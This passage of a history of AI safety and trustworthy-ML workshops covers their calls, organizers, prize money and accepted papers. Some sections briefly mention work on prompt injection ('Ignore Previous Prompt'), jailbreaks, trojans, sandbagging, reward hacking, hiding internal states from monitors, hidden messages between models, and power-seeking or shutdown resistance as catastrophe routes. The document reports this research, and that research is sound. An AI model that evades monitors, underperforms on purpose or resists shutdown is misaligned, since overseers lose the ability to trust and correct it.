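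Organizers reused some text from one workshop to the next. In 2019 Li, Song and their co-organizers hoped to "clarify the foundations of" secure and private machine learning. The 2021 organizers used the same phrase about secure and safe machine learning, and the 2022 organizers used it about trustworthy machine learning. This suggests that Li, the only person who worked on all three workshops, used the three names for much the same research, though the evidence is weak because organizers also reuse old proposals to save time.

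The organizers of a 2023 ICLR workshop also saw a connection. Their list of eight earlier events, ICLR's *Related Workshops*, runs from "Machine Learning and Computer Security" in 2017, through the 2019, 2020 and 2021 workshops on security and trust, to the NeurIPS workshop of 2022. It omits "Safe Machine Learning" and the workshops on uncertainty and debugging, so the organizers evidently thought of the tradition as one of security research.

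### How alignment and agents entered the calls

By 2025 the organizers were mostly new. ResponsibleFM, a workshop on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models, met in Mexico City on 30 November as part of NeurIPS. NeurIPS lists Song among the 18 organizers, but the workshop's own site, NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM)* (2025), lists her as one of four advisers. Safety was one of seven qualities that the organizers wanted researchers to define and measure, along with fairness, truthfulness, privacy, explainability, robustness and cultural awareness. The topics closest to safety were defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

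Five months later, ICLR hosted "Principled Design for Trustworthy AI" in Rio de Janeiro. Francesco Croce, who had presented *RobustBench* in 2021, was an organizer, but Li and Song were not. The organizers treated safety as one of four technical areas of trustworthiness, alongside interpretability, robustness and uncertainty. The table compares their topics, from *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (ICLR, 2026), with those in the *Call for Papers* (ICLR, 2021) for "Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems".

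| Subject | 2021 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | Attacks during training and use; tested and certified defences | Adversarial attacks and defences |
| Formal verification | Included | Included, with safety guarantees |
| Interpretability | Explainable and interpretable AI | Interpretability as a means of controlling a model and stepping in |
| Monitoring | Not listed | Checks on a model's written reasoning; real-time monitoring |
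| Alignment | Not listed | Safety alignment; keeping an agent's long-term goals in line with what the user intends |
| Agents | Not listed | Failures in planning and action; groups of agents; audits of agents in use |
| Advanced AI | "Futuristic concerns about AI safety" | No separate topic |

Neither ResponsibleFM nor the 2022 workshop on social responsibility listed alignment or agents among its topics, so both subjects seem to have entered this group of calls only in 2026. That was late for these conferences, since NIPS had hosted "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017.

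Authors turned to agents sooner than organizers did. In 2021 Hendrycks, Li, Song and two colleagues presented a paper on moral scenarios for reinforcement learning agents, and three of that year's 50 titles mention agents. In 2026, 12 of 144 did, only a slightly larger share. The 2021 papers on agents were about reinforcement learning, while most of the 2026 ones are about language models that use computers, work in groups or need supervision.

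"Alignment" is harder to count because it has more than one meaning. It appears in no title from 2021 and, in some form, in ten from 2026. One of the ten is about matching images with text, a sense the organizers also used when they listed "cross-modal alignment" as a topic.

"Trustworthy AI for Good" goes further beyond the individual model. It met at ICML in Seoul on 10 July 2026, and a second edition is due at NeurIPS in Paris, which holds its workshops on 12 and 13 December. The Seoul organizers included Rada Mihalcea and Joan Nwatu, who had given a joint talk at ResponsibleFM. According to ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good Workshop*, AI safety researchers often look at what one model can do, while policy and social good researchers look at what happens when large populations use it. The organizers wanted to connect the two. ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) lists alignment, red teaming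 and monitoring after release under trustworthy models, with separate topics on disinformation, public institutions and cooperation between AI systems.

The organizers of the Paris edition, NeurIPS's *Trustworthy AI for Good (AI4GOOD) Workshop*, argue more directly that trustworthy AI has to go beyond model security and isolated safety checks. The risks they name include concentrated power, unequal access and dependence on a small number of AI providers. A model could pass every test in the 2019 calls and still contribute to all these risks.

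### Is the label too loose?

The term "trustworthy machine learning" covers stolen models, biased bail decisions and the concentration of power, so it may not identify a distinct subject at all. Six of the workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 2026 have some form of the word "trust" in their titles, including one on quantum machine learning, one on language models that evaluate the output of other models, and one on health care.

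The organizers of ICML's 2026 workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts As Trustworthy?* made the more serious complaint that machine learning researchers use words such as "explainability" and "reliability" colloquially, without enough attention to what policymakers and affected users mean by them. A mathematically precise objective can still miss what people wanted from an explanation. The organizers therefore asked for papers on what counts as an explanation, for whom and why, and on what reliability means beyond accuracy. The seven organizers ICML names include the machine learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Fanny Yang, so the criticism did not come only from philosophers.

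Fairness, for example, has more than one definition, and a call for "fair" models leaves open which one to aim for. Under demographic parity, a lender approves the same share of applicants from each group. Under equalized odds, qualified applicants have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified applicants. At the 2022 workshop on social responsibility, Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh considered records in which earlier decision-makers had wrongly marked some qualified people from a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They showed that a model trained on those records can still achieve demographic parity but will violate equalized odds.

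The organizers of the trust workshops had noticed the problem. Papernot gave a talk called "What Does it Mean for ML to be Trustworthy" at ICML in 2021, five years before the philosophers' workshop. The 2020 organizers invited authors to challenge existing definitions of ethics in machine learning. Rigorous definitions came first among the topics at ResponsibleFM.

Better definitions would stop researchers from misunderstanding each other, but that answers only half of the complaint. The philosophers also doubted that the definitions capture what users care about. The Lp ball illustrates this worry, because it is exact and easy to test but, by the 2020 organizers' own account, a poor guide to whether a real system is secure. The strongest argument for trustworthy machine learning is that researchers can measure it now, but this argument is weaker to the extent that they have measured the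 wrong thing.

A loose label does help a workshop bring strangers together, though it is less useful to someone who needs to know whether a particular system is safe. The Seoul organizers told authors who were unsure whether their papers fitted the workshop to submit them anyway, and thanked 237 reviewers by name.

### Does it leave out more capable systems?

Critics with long-term worries object instead that an agent could be impossible for attackers to fool, leak no personal data and treat every group alike, yet still pursue a goal nobody gave it or resist people who try to switch it off. The 2019 calls for these workshops contain hardly anything about either possibility.

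The 2021 organizers could reply that the last item in their call was on futuristic concerns. They also wrote that future practitioners should prepare to reduce "the risks of unintended behaviors of sophisticated ML models", and the NeurIPS organizers repeated that line in 2022. Catherine Olsson, who had discussed the overlap between near-term and long-term safety at ICLR in 2019, was on the closing panel in 2021.

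The programme gives this reply little support. Apart from the paper on moral scenarios, few if any 2021 titles seem to take up the invitation. Even money meant for long-term safety went to near-term work. ICLR (2021) reports that $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant went to the best paper, on federated learning, which lets many devices train a model without pooling their data. *RobustBench* received $500, and the grant also paid for free conference registrations. The funder may have regarded such research as groundwork for later problems, as the organizers of "Safe Machine Learning" did.

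By 2026 the objection was much weaker. The papers at "Principled Design for Trustworthy AI" include two on reward hacking, one on detecting sabotage and one on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Another paper there, *Neural Chameleons*, is about language models that learn to hide their internal states from monitors. Most of this work would have counted as long-term safety in 2019, but it now meets the standard of measurement that work on adversarial examples once met.

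But this approach is limited, because organizers who ask for what researchers can measure now will add a danger to the call only after some system has displayed it or something close to it. That rule is reasonable for faults that developers can repair afterward, but bad for a failure that nobody could undo, such as human extinction, which none of these calls mentions.

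## The view that workshops should discuss existential risk openly (NeurIPS 2022)

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The organizers of the "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety" at NeurIPS 2022 wanted authors to discuss it in their papers and offered $50,000 in prizes to those who discussed it well. They offered another $50,000 for the best papers on safety, which did not have to mention extinction.

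NeurIPS's *Workshops*, the official list for 2022, names five organizers for the workshop: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Of the five, only Krakovna had organized "Safe Machine Learning" at ICLR in 2019, though Carlini had reviewed papers for it. Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt had each helped run earlier workshops on reliability, security or uncertainty.

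How openly the organizers discussed existential risk depended on their audience. Their description on the official conference list mentioned "long-term and long-tail safety risks" (long-tail means rare but severe) and did not use the word "existential". Someone who only skimmed that list would have seen a workshop about unusual inputs, anomalies and cyberattacks. In the ML Safety Newsletter, which goes to machine learning researchers with some interest in safety, the organizers promised cash awards for papers on reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". To people who already worried about advanced AI, they called the same awards "X-Risk Analysis Prizes".

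### Online on 9 December

NeurIPS ran for two weeks in 2022, first in person and then online. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* that they had accepted 63 of 106 proposals. They scheduled 48 workshops in person for 2 and 3 December and 15, including the safety workshop, online for 9 December.

The workshop probably took place on 9 December. Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* gives that date, and *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter issued on the day of the workshop, is the edition for week 49, which began on 5 December. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), a video of the workshop's panel, is dated 2 December, which may be when someone uploaded the file.

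"Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning" met online the same day, so the two workshops competed for an audience. Bo Li organized that workshop and also sat on the safety workshop's panel with Sharon Li and Dorsa Sadigh. The online format probably hurt the safety workshop, which hoped to reach newcomers, because nobody could wander in from another session.

### Four headings

The organizers sorted safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. These headings came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, including Steinhardt. Hendrycks and colleagues originally called the fourth heading "External Safety" and renamed it in a later version.

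The table gives the workshop's aim for each heading. The problems and scores are from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which gives each problem a rough score for how neglected it was, from 1 (many people work on it) to 3 (few do).

| Heading | Aim | Problems, with neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers and highly unusual situations | Adversarial robustness (1) |
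| Monitoring | Detect anomalies, malicious use and unintended functions | Interpretable uncertainty (1), transparency (1), anomaly detection (2), trojans (2) |
| Alignment | Build models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify | Honesty (3), aversion to power (3), moral decision-making (3), clarifying values (3) |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce wider risks, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by public servants | Cyberdefence (3), better judgement among leaders (3), cooperation (3) |

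An academic could most easily enter under robustness or monitoring. Someone who studied adversarial examples, calibration, unfamiliar inputs or trojans in 2022 could submit current work and describe it as safety research. Trojans are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a face recognition system that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

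Newcomers to alignment had much less to build on. Systemic safety was also neglected, but security researchers could already contribute, since many of them used machine learning to detect malware and intruders. Hendrycks and Mazeika rated cyberdefence the most tractable of the twelve problems. According to Krakovna, the 2019 ICLR panel on research priorities had also recommended work on cybersecurity.

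Readers could find the four headings reasonable without accepting an argument about extinction. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used examples from ordinary engineering to argue for starting safety work early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They described how Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor, after which two crashes killed 346 people. They also wanted to give other researchers time to find mistakes, citing Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone noticed the flaw.

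### The case for naming existential risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika published their argument for discussing extinction in June 2022, a few months before the workshop's deadline. They observed that existential risk motivates much safety research, but that the literature lacked a grounded discussion of it. If authors do not write down how their work is supposed to help, nobody can check their reasoning.

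Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed a formula from the study of industrial accidents:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

At a chemical plant, the owner can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The workshop's headings fit the same formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces people's exposure to hazards, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three. The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula can help organize a discussion but cannot be used to calculate risk.

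They also argued that existential risks differ in kind from ordinary ones. Engineers measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. For most products, another nine eventually isn't worth the cost. But if a single failure would permanently end civilization, each extra nine makes civilization last ten times longer on average, because failure is ten times less likely in a given period. Hendrycks and Mazeika admitted that this calculation is simplistic. It assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes so fast. Even if the factor isn't exactly ten, reliability that is good enough for a spam filter may be far too low for a system that could end civilization.

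A further step in Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument is much weaker. They divided risk by people's ability to cope with an accident, set that ability to zero for an existential catastrophe, and concluded that the risk is infinite. If so, any project with the slightest chance of preventing extinction would be infinitely valuable, and researchers would have no way to choose between projects. In practice, they didn't rely on this infinite value, because they chose between problems by comparing how important, neglected and tractable they were.

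The argument about neglect is the most relevant to workshops. Researchers may avoid a problem because their colleagues do not consider it respectable. A workshop at NeurIPS could make it more normal to discuss existential risk, so the first people to do so would face less disapproval. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that some estimates of the risk were below 10% for the next century, and compared preparing for it with preparing for a pandemic. They did not ask readers to believe that catastrophe was likely.

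They described eight ways AI could contribute to such a catastrophe, and called them speculative. One was power-seeking. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent with many tasks has a reason to acquire it. Another was enfeeblement, in which people hand over so many functions to machines that they lose the knowledge to govern themselves. The list also included deception, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, and AI weapons, which might worry even a researcher who considered rogue machines far-fetched.

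### Was it the first?

The organizers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize existential risk and discuss it explicitly. This is probably true if taken literally. Krakovna's report on "Safe Machine Learning" refers to "long-term safety" and "value alignment" but never mentions existential risk or extinction, and the closest phrase in the 2021 ICLR call was "futuristic concerns".

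The 2022 organizers were the first to ask authors to follow a danger through to its consequences. Without that request, a paper on an agent that resists being switched off can describe the mechanism in full without discussing what happens to people if the agent succeeds. The workshop was not the first on dangers from advanced AI, because NIPS had hosted "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017.

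### What an author had to write

To win one of the risk analysis prizes, authors had to explain how their research related to existential risk. They also had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already designed a questionnaire for this purpose, which they called an x-risk sheet, and filled it in for five papers as examples. The newsletter's notice of the prizes does not mention the sheet, so authors may have been free to use another format. It has fifteen questions:

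- Eight are about long-term effects. They ask which dangers the work reduces, directly or indirectly, and for a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also ask whether the results are fragile, and whether safety would come at the expense of a system's usefulness.
- Six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, including how the work might hasten the arrival of existential risks.
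- The last invites clarifications and doubts.

A researcher working on trojans, for example, could write that a model with a hidden trigger resembles an advanced system that behaves well until it has the chance to do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika made this comparison. An honest analysis would add that the resemblance is limited, because a person plants a trojan on purpose, while the advanced system might develop its plan without anyone putting it there.

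The questions about capabilities are there because a safety score can improve simply as a model becomes more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies and found that the two rose together. A researcher could therefore report better anomaly detection after only training a more accurate classifier, work that would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted authors to show an improvement beyond what greater accuracy would bring.

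By this standard, some popular alignment research looks doubtful. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training a language model on users' preferences can make it more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. Krakovna had listed preference learning among the safety problems in 2019. The workshop's organizers therefore started with different ideas of what counts as safety research.

### The money and the winners

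$100,000 was an unusually large amount for a workshop to give away in prizes. ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability gave away $1,750 two years later. But large prizes were common in AI safety in the autumn of 2022. The same issue of the newsletter advertised $50,000 for detecting trojans, $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse, $625,000 for forecasting world events with machine learning, and an FTX Future Fund competition with individual prizes of up to $1.5 million. The fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November.

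The workshop's prize money probably came at least partly from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $1,433,000 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by Hendrycks, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). Most of the grant's description concerns a fellowship for philosophers, but the grant also supported prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. These competitions may include the workshop, the trojan competition at the same conference, or both. The grant is dated February 2023, two months after the workshop, so the Center may have promised the prizes before it received this money.

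The organizers accepted more than a hundred papers, about three times as many as "Safe Machine Learning" had, and gave ten of them best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* by AE Studio, a software company. AE Studio won one of the awards for "Ignore Previous Prompt", which showed that simple inputs could make a language model abandon its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. The paper was timely because OpenAI had released ChatGPT about a week before the workshop, and hundreds of users were already posting ways around its restrictions.

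Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate of Oxford won another best-paper award. They studied how to penalize a reinforcement learning agent for side effects while still letting it finish its task.

"Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents", by the doctoral student Aidan Kierans with Hananel Hazan and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, won one of the prizes for risk analysis. The UConn School of Computing's announcement, *Kierans, Hazan, Dori-Hacohen paper Receives Award* (2023), called the prize the "AI Risk Analysis Award" and did not mention existential risk, so readers would not have learned from it what the prize was for.

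*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* summarizes fifteen of the accepted papers. Several are work that security and robustness researchers already did, such as attacks on malware detectors and ways to detect adversarial examples. Others are about alignment. In one study, debate did not help people answer questions better, which is discouraging for the proposal that people could supervise advanced AI by having systems argue with each other. Another study traced how a language model identifies who receives something in a sentence. The newsletter's writers chose the papers they found most interesting, so their selection doesn't show how the hundred or so papers were divided among the headings.

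One of the fifteen papers proposed a better formula for predicting how a model's performance changes with its size. Such a formula might help people anticipate a dangerous ability, but it would also help a company decide whether to build a larger model. The x-risk sheet includes questions about this kind of double effect.

### Did the prizes buy wording?

One objection is that prize money can get researchers to discuss existential risk without convincing them that it is real. A researcher with a finished paper on adversarial examples could add a page about preventing a future catastrophe, collect a prize and never think about the subject again. Since NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, the researcher could then delete the page before submitting the paper to another conference.

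Hendrycks and Mazeika made such a page easier to write by not asking researchers to prove a direct link between their work and a particular disaster. They reasoned that accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes, so an author could point to indirect benefits instead, such as cheaper safety features or a more careful culture among developers. They were right about accidents, but almost any paper on reliability can claim such a benefit. The questions about capabilities are harder to answer with stock phrases, but no single answer on the sheet is enough to establish whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

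The same paper contains a defence of prizes. Hendrycks and Mazeika counted a field's incentives among the causes of accidents, including whether people are rewarded for safety improvements that don't advance capabilities. A prize changes that incentive directly. They also thought that research sets precedents, so concerns that seem odd at first become normal once enough people have written about them. On this view, the wording itself has some value. An author who writes the analysis only for the money still has to read the arguments, and reviewers and other readers then see them too. The author's beliefs hardly matter when the research itself is useful, since a good trojan detector works just as well if its inventor dismisses the risk of extinction.

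This defence is reasonable if the aim was to produce useful papers or a more open discussion. It is less convincing if the aim was to recruit people who would keep working on existential risk after the prizes ended, which takes conviction or at least continued funding. AE Studio's case shows how hard it is to tell whether the workshop did this. After winning its award, the company wrote that its mission now included close attention to existential risk from misaligned AI. But it didn't credit the workshop with the change, its award category didn't require any such statement, and the essay containing the statement also advertised for clients. The Center for AI Safety later tried to estimate how much research the workshop had produced for its cost.

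The organizers do not appear to have held the workshop again. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists it among past projects and mentions no later edition. The Center continued to offer prizes outside the conferences, including $250,000 for new ways to measure AI risks. It also brought its concern to a much larger audience with the "Statement on AI Risk", an open letter signed by hundreds of AI experts and public figures.

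## The view that ethics and safety researchers should share a venue (SoLaR, 2023 to 2025)

Researchers in AI ethics study the harm that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. They often call this work FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Some of them distrust talk of existential risk because they think it draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting today. The organizers of "Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research" (SoLaR) wanted these researchers to share a workshop with people in AI safety.

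SoLaR met at NeurIPS in December 2023 and December 2024, and at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2025. In 2019, the organizers of "Safe Machine Learning" tried to join near-term and long-term safety by sorting their problems into one technical scheme. SoLaR's organizers started instead from language models, which both ethics and safety researchers had begun to study. At the first workshop, one paper tested how well the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 recognizes stereotypes, and another examined what happens inside the same model when it lies.

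### The case for a coalition

The initial argument was short. *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (NeurIPS 2023) argued that researchers should address the risks of language models from the early stages of development. It listed fairness, equity, accountability, transparency and safety as shared commitments, without ranking them. It also invited contributions from philosophy, law and policy, to start a discussion between disciplines about how language models affect society. Those fields can address questions that experiments can't settle, such as what a model ought to refuse and who is liable when it does harm.

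A year later, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (NeurIPS 2024) was more explicit. It listed dialogue between communities as one of the workshop's two goals, with AI safety and FATE as the first example. The text refers to the workshop as "proposed herein", so it probably comes from the proposal the organizers wrote to persuade the workshop chairs.

Two of the 2023 papers are better arguments for a shared venue than the ones the organizers gave. In the best paper, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach studied how well GPT-4's safeguards work in languages with little training data. Poor coverage of these languages used to look like a fairness problem, since it mainly affected the people who speak them. Yong and his co-authors argued that it now puts all users at risk.

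Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell started from alignment and arrived at a question of fairness. Developers commonly train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. People choose for different reasons, and the data usually don't record those reasons. The three researchers proved that standard training then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer scores well if people often prefer it to the alternatives:

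score(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other answers b

Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and A is worth one point more than B to each of them. The other 40 find A insulting, and to each of them it is worth ten points less than B. A wins by 60 votes to 40, even though the majority gains 60 points in total and the minority loses 400. Whether a majority should be able to do this to a minority is a familiar question in ethics, and it also arises in the usual method for alignment. The researchers addressed the problem by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, which also made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

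### Who organized it

Twelve people organized the first workshop, four more than NeurIPS now allows. Judging by their published work, five had worked mainly on alignment. David Krueger, Usman Anwar and Xin Chen co-wrote "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", a 2023 survey of what can go wrong when developers train models on people's judgements. Robert Kirk had studied how the same training affects the variety of a model's answers. Samuel Bowman had worked on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

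Three others came from research on language and fairness. Su Lin Blodgett studies bias in language technology. Kawin Ethayarajh had written about gender associations in word embeddings, and Laura Ruis had tested whether language models can infer what a speaker implies.

Alan Chan and Yawen Duan were closest to governance. They and Krueger had contributed to "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems", a paper at the 2023 meeting of FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Chan also co-wrote three papers at the first SoLaR, including a proposal for an international consortium to evaluate AI risks. Jakob Foerster and Roberta Raileanu, who worked mainly on reinforcement learning, don't clearly belong to any of these groups.

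Some of the twelve had already disagreed in print. Bowman had helped create CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 test for stereotypes in language models. A year later, in "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon", Blodgett and her colleagues criticized it and three similar tests, arguing that such tests often fail to make clear what they measure. SoLaR's 2024 call included this criticism among its suggested examples.

Six of the twelve organizers returned in 2024, all from alignment or governance: Krueger, Anwar, Chen, Kirk, Chan and Duan. Blodgett, Ethayarajh and Ruis did not return, but the group still had a mixture of backgrounds because the newcomers were mostly language researchers: Yejin Choi, Maarten Sap, Liwei Jiang, Valentina Pyatkin, Kayo Yin and Abulhair Saparov. Choi, Sap, Jiang and Pyatkin also co-wrote a paper at that workshop on moderating language models in a way that people can inspect and adjust.

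### What the calls asked for

The 2024 call lists nine subjects, including bias and exclusion, privacy, interpretability, applications for social good, and "Safety, robustness, and alignment". The organizers cited examples under each, often from both communities. For auditing, they cited "AI auditing: The broken bus on the road to AI accountability", which Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, co-wrote. They also cited "Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits", by a group that included Krueger and Chan. Auditing is a natural subject for a coalition because auditors need access to the model whether they are looking for racial bias or dangerous abilities.

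Philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers had their own track in 2024, with separate reviewers. The organizers suggested papers on economic effects, risk assessment, regulation, and the philosophy of alignment and safety, and welcomed anything suitable for FAccT. They also accepted position papers. Unlike scientific papers, law and philosophy papers could already have been formally published, as long as they had appeared outside the main machine learning venues. A legal scholar could therefore present a published article to an audience that would probably never have read it in a law journal.

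The subjects hardly changed from year to year. The 2023 description already had the same five commitments and invitation to other disciplines. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) repeats the 2024 list of subjects word for word, including a stray hyphen in the middle of "commitment". This is weak evidence that the organizers' priorities stayed the same, since they may have copied the old page.

The 2025 organizers made two small changes. They stated that all papers would be non-archival, although the 2024 workshop had no formal proceedings either. They also described the second track more broadly, as covering theory, policy, and experiments outside the usual methods of machine learning, such as studies with human participants (SoLaR, 2025).

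### The speakers

The invited speakers in 2023 were well balanced between ethics and safety. Diyi Yang spoke on language models and culture, Raji on evaluating real-world harms, and Choi on privacy and on serving people with different values. On the safety side, Andy Zou spoke on jailbreaks, and the alignment researcher Owain Evans spoke on whether language models can reason without writing out their steps. The economist Anton Korinek covered both economic disruption and alignment.

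The three papers the organizers chose for short talks were just as varied. One was the best-paper winner, on GPT-4's safeguards. Another presented a dataset of subtle misogyny in film subtitles. The third tested whether an AI assistant could infer a group's norms by watching simulated players divide money. The assistant learned norms such as selfishness and altruism but generalized poorly when the players divided grams of medicine instead.

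For 2024, SoLaR lists talks on interpretability, robustness, culture, law and the UK government's research into the effects of advanced AI on society. It had only three invited speakers in 2025. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the safety and ethics of AI agents in health care, and Golnoosh Farnadi, who works on algorithmic fairness, also spoke. David Duvenaud, an organizer of "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017, gave a talk called "Alignment is Not Enough", on how institutions and states might seek power once very capable AI exists. Ethics researchers might have as much to contribute on that subject as alignment researchers.

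### Which side supplied the papers

The organizers could choose a balanced set of speakers, but the mix of papers depended on who submitted. The table assigns each of the 60 papers from 2023 to one subject, based on the main question in its abstract.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and how training data represent people | 12 | Gender preferences in sentences without gendered wording |
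| Alignment, including training on preferences and removing unwanted behaviour | 11 | The voting rule hidden in preference training |
| Security, privacy and detection of machine-written text | 10 | Privacy of people whose writing developers use for training |
| Reliability and other studies of model behaviour | 9 | Whether personality tests for humans work on language models |
| Interpretability | 8 | The parts of Llama 2 involved in lying |
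| More capable or more autonomous systems | 5 | Whether a model can tell a test from real use |
| Governance and accountability | 5 | Outside scrutiny of leading developers |

Safety researchers supplied more papers, but the size of their lead depends on what counts as safety. Alignment and advanced systems together account for 16 papers, compared with 12 on bias and representation. The paper on voting rules could count as fairness research, and so could one on who gets to define "alignment". Moving both would leave 14 on each side. But if interpretability and the four papers on jailbreaks or other harmful outputs also count as safety, the safety total rises to 28.

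Some of the papers measured bias in language models. Catarina Belém and her colleagues tested more than 20 models on sentences that contained no words strongly associated with either gender. The models were still biased toward one gender in roughly 60% to 95% of the sentences. Messi Lee and two co-authors found that ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans.

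The safety papers included early work on problems that later became prominent. Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Evans tested models' knowledge of their own situation, because a model that knows it is being tested could behave differently during the test. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr asked how people could check a system that outperforms them at a task. They looked for contradictions and found, for example, that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions.

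Few papers had authors from both communities. One that did was "Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs", whose ten authors included Markus Anderljung, who works on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic ethics. They argued that decisions about the most capable models should not be left to their developers, and set out what outside examiners would need, including access, independence and resources.

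Ethics papers did not catch up with safety papers in 2024. Eight of the 60 titles from 2023 refer to fairness, bias or stereotypes, as do eight of the 71 from 2024. Other titles from 2024 concern sandbagging, reward hacking, hidden messages between models, and legal liability for AI agents. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper on cultural differences may be about fairness without using the word. Still, the organizers' appeal to FATE researchers by name doesn't seem to have attracted many more papers on those researchers' central subjects.

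### The move to COLM

The third workshop took place at COLM in Montreal on 10 October 2025. The organizers gave no reason for the move from NeurIPS in their call or on the workshop's website. COLM suited the workshop because the whole conference is about language models, but it is much smaller than NeurIPS. More than a thousand researchers attended COLM that year, according to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a report by CNTR, a research centre at Brown University.

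NeurIPS still had a workshop with similar aims in 2025. ResponsibleFM was meant to bring together researchers, ethicists, policymakers and affected communities, and its description mentioned fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. Its organizers did not present it as SoLaR's successor.

There seems to have been no fourth edition in 2026. SoLaR is not among the workshops that NeurIPS accepted that year, or among the 44 that *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* lists (Neu and Paquette, 2026). COLM (2026) set aside 9 October for workshops, so it could have hosted another edition, but no call for one has come to light. ICML 2026 had separate workshops on several of SoLaR's subjects, including AI governance, culture, and pluralistic alignment, which aims to align AI with people whose values differ.

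### Does a shared room hide the disagreement?

Sharing a workshop may make the two groups look closer than they are. People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe will want new researchers, grants and laws to deal with that danger first, while those who find it far-fetched will see the same spending as a loss to people who face discrimination now. Under SoLaR's calls for papers, authors never had to choose between these priorities, and they could present work on stereotypes or on deceptive models without taking the other subject seriously.

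In a paper at the first workshop, Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale described a similar problem with the word "alignment". They compared it to an "empty signifier", a term from political theory for a word that can unite different groups because it has no fixed meaning. They wanted researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour matter, how to define them, and who decides. "Socially responsible" is open to the same criticism, since almost anyone can support it and the calls for papers don't define it.

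A vague label does have the advantage of not deterring people from attending. In CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025), an attendee described a talk at COLM, without naming the session. The presenter asked anyone who thought AI would *not* replace all the important economic aspects of society to raise a hand. Only the attendee did, and the presenter said the talk probably wasn't for them. The attendee stayed, but others might not have. The groups were still distinct enough that Nicholas Carlini, speaking at COLM the day before SoLaR, mapped the "camps" of AI safety research. His talk covered harms ranging from chatbots that flatter their users to existential risk.

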